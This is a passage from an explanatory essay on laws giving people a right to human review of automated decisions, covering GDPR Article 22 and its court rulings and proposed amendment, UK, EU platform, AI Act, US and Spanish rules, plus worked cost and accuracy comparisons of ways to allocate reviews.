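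Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right they have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for both sides. If Article 22 is a prohibition, a firm breaks the law even when nobody objects, which matters because most people don't challenge decisions against them.

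### Two credit checks in court

The EU's Court of Justice favoured the prohibition in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

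The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind an employee who nearly always follows the score. But it doesn't specify how strong the reliance must be, so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case in 20 can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their data. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula isn't.

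A firm also can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. Mr J, who never learned what had counted against him at HSBC, would have had a stronger claim under this ruling.

A newer EU law on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, is even closer to the $75 review. If a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower can ask a person to explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision. This applies even if an employee also takes part in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid the duty by adding one.

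### The plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amended article would list the conditions under which firms may use automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

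The three exceptions would stay the same, so this part of the change is mostly one of emphasis. A more practical change is that, under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. On a strict reading of the current rule, automated lending is hardly ever necessary, because banks lent money without it for centuries. The change would remove that objection, and lenders would have less need to ask for consent. The right to human intervention would survive, because it is in the third paragraph of Article 22 and the proposal replaces only the first two.

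EU governments have resisted some of this. According to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, their May 2026 draft restored the "right not to be subject" wording. It also moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but doesn't bind them. He thinks this weakens the Commission's most useful clarification. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament begin once it has its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree on a new one.

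### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as someone's health or ethnicity. A firm must still tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result.

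A borrower who is refused a loan therefore has much the same remedy in London as in Paris, but less ground for objecting to the automation itself. The Act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so British firms can't avoid the rules with a token human signature either.

### Platforms, riders and high-risk AI

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a human being may suspend or close a worker's account or end her contract. Workers can also ask for a review of other important decisions, such as a refusal to pay, and the platform must answer within two weeks. The directive protects the employees who oversee the software from punishment for overruling it. Article 22 has no such protection, although an underwriter who overrules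 the software may have to answer for the loan.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Instagram and all other online platforms except the smaller ones must let users in the EU appeal against a suspended or closed account for free. Software can't decide these appeals alone. Qualified staff must supervise them, though supervising them may not mean reading each file.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a new decision. The right applies to decisions with significant effects that rely on a "high-risk" system, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, even if a person made the final choice. The person affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, the EU has delayed its rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, so people may be able to make little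 use of the right before then.

### American laws

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. A borrower who is refused credit there has a legal right to the lender's specific reasons, but not to have a human underwriter review the decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually and use independent medical judgement. Requiring individual review is a sensible response to doctors signing refusals in batches, but neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

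These laws also leave out many patients because states generally can't regulate the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Federal rules already require a clinician to review Medicare Advantage denials made on medical grounds, yet insurers reversed most of the denials that patients appealed.

In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people by AI alone, about a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated management. Courts have set similar limits. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* describes a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that a risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. A judge must be involved but may still read the score.

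### A person on the phone

Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies and providers of essential services, such as energy and telecoms, to let customers who call speak to a person. It gave firms a year to adapt. The law doesn't require that person to have the power to reverse a decision, so it would have helped the Greek motorbike buyer to complain but wouldn't have improved his chance of a loan.

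| Law | Who may use it | What a person must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant decision by software alone, on request | Reconsider it, with power to change it | Free, with narrow exceptions |
| UK Act of 2025 | Much the same people, on request | Reconsider it | The Act sets no fee |
| EU AI Act | People significantly affected by high-risk AI, on request | Explain the decision | The Act sets no fee |
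| Platform Work Directive | App workers, with no request needed for account closures | Decide closures and review other decisions | The directive sets no fee |
| Digital Services Act | Users of larger online platforms, on appeal | Supervise the appeal | Free |
| Arizona and California insurance laws | Patients in the plans covered, automatically | Make or individually review medical denials | No fee |
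| California firing law | Employees, automatically | Take part in the decision to fire | No fee |
| Spanish customer service law | Customers of the firms covered, on request | Talk to the customer | No premium-rate calls |

Automatic protection covers people who would never have complained, but it is expensive because a clinician has to look at every medical denial, including the obvious ones.

### The case for a right

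One argument for these laws is that they protect dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, describes the rule as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The exceptions are odd given that aim, since a person can lose the protection by ticking a consent box. A clerk who confirms a score without reading the file doesn't treat that person with much dignity either. Dignity is a better reason to give people a hearing than to require that a human make the decision.

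Accountability is a better reason. Huq retells Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious employee looked into it. A legal right would give people like her someone whose job is to look into such errors, and a regulator could ask that person to explain a failure to act.

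The third argument is about equality. Lévesque thinks people resent systems whose errors about individuals are accepted because they perform well on average, especially when influential people can avoid those systems. Letting everyone opt out would remove that grievance, provided reviewers had enough time to treat ordinary people the way they treat influential ones.

Lévesque's complaint fits an idea that Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan call the right to be an exception. A rule drawn from data can work well on average and still fail somebody whose life is unusual, such as the applicant whose income fell while she nursed her father. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decider shouldn't assume that the rule fits a person, and should be more certain that it does the more harm the decision could do. Meeting this standard doesn't necessarily require a human. Software that recognised an unusual file and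 asked for more evidence would go some way towards it, while a hurried underwriter might not.

### Huq's alternative

Huq tests four grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none justifies it. The grounds are overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to society at large. He also doubts that human and machine decisions are as distinct as the right assumes, because people choose the software's data and goal. The real dispute is therefore about when people get involved.

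His warning about harm to others comes from Flint, Michigan, where officials were replacing dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding them, went back to human judgement and found far fewer. When crews dig up safe pipes, some households with dangerous ones wait longer for replacements.

Huq would prefer that people have a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the events happen. For example, about 30 of every 100 borrowers given a 30% chance of default should default. A regulator with a lender's records can check this, and correcting a badly calibrated model helps everyone it judges, including people who would never have appealed.

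Calibration alone does little to protect an individual. If the lender refuses all 100 of those borrowers, about 70 people who would have repaid get no loan, yet the model is still perfectly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated for the wrong goal, like the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. Huq presumably wants the right to cover more than calibration, since he also offers it as an answer to discrimination and unfair procedure. But a borrower would still struggle to prove a statistical fault from one refusal, so regulators or class actions would have to do most of the enforcing. By contrast, she could use a right to correct her own file without knowing anything about other borrowers.

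Someone also has to pay for free reviews. Suppose a lender refuses 700 of 1,000 applicants, all 700 ask for a review, and each review costs the lender $40. If the lender eventually approves 360 people and passes the $28,000 on to them, each pays about $78 extra. If only 100 people ask for a review, each borrower pays about $13 extra. Applicants also wait longer when reviewers are busy, and their results depend more on which reviewer they get.

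### Who should get the reviewer's time

A firm or a legislature can sell human review, allocate it by rank, give it to everyone by right, or target it at cases where the stakes are high and the software is unsure. The earlier example, in which a reviewer reverses 60% of mistaken refusals and 15% of correct ones, helps show how each method affects accuracy.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and the lender has time for 100 proper reviews. Assume that people who pay are twice as likely as average to have a good case, because they know their own circumstances, and that important customers are no more likely than anyone else to have one. Assume also that 40 of the 100 refusals the software is least sure about are mistaken. For the universal right, the lender hires enough staff to review all 1,000:

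| Rule | Reviews | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Rank | 100 | 6 | 13.5 | 107.5 |
| Universal right | 1,000 | 60 | 135 | 175 |
| Targeting | 100 | 24 | 9 | 85 |

Targeting is the only rule here that makes decisions more accurate overall. Under the universal right, 195 of the people refused get a loan, more than under any other rule, but most of those loans are mistakes. Selling reviews does better than allocating them by rank only if buyers know they have a good case, as assumed here. Charging a fee also excludes people with good cases who can't afford it, while allocating by rank favours people who could cause the firm trouble.

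Targeted review is better than reviewing everyone unless a mistaken refusal does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a mistaken approval. Reviewing everyone also takes ten times the staff. Refusing a car loan by mistake probably falls below that threshold, while refusing rehabilitation after a stroke may well be above it. This is a reasonable argument for requiring a clinician for every medical denial while giving refused borrowers something more limited.

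A universal right that people have to invoke won't reach everyone, because it favours those who know about it and have the confidence to use it. If the lender doesn't hire more staff, reviews will also be shorter, and the 60% will probably fall.

Targeted review depends on the software flagging doubtful cases, and it may assign high confidence to a decision about an applicant whose file leaves out the one fact that matters. Letting anyone submit new evidence for free, to be read by a person, would catch some of these mistakes without a full review for all 1,000. A lender could also cut its costs by setting the threshold for doubt so high that hardly any case qualifies. A regulator would have to set that threshold, or have outside reviewers check a random sample of the high-confidence refusals.
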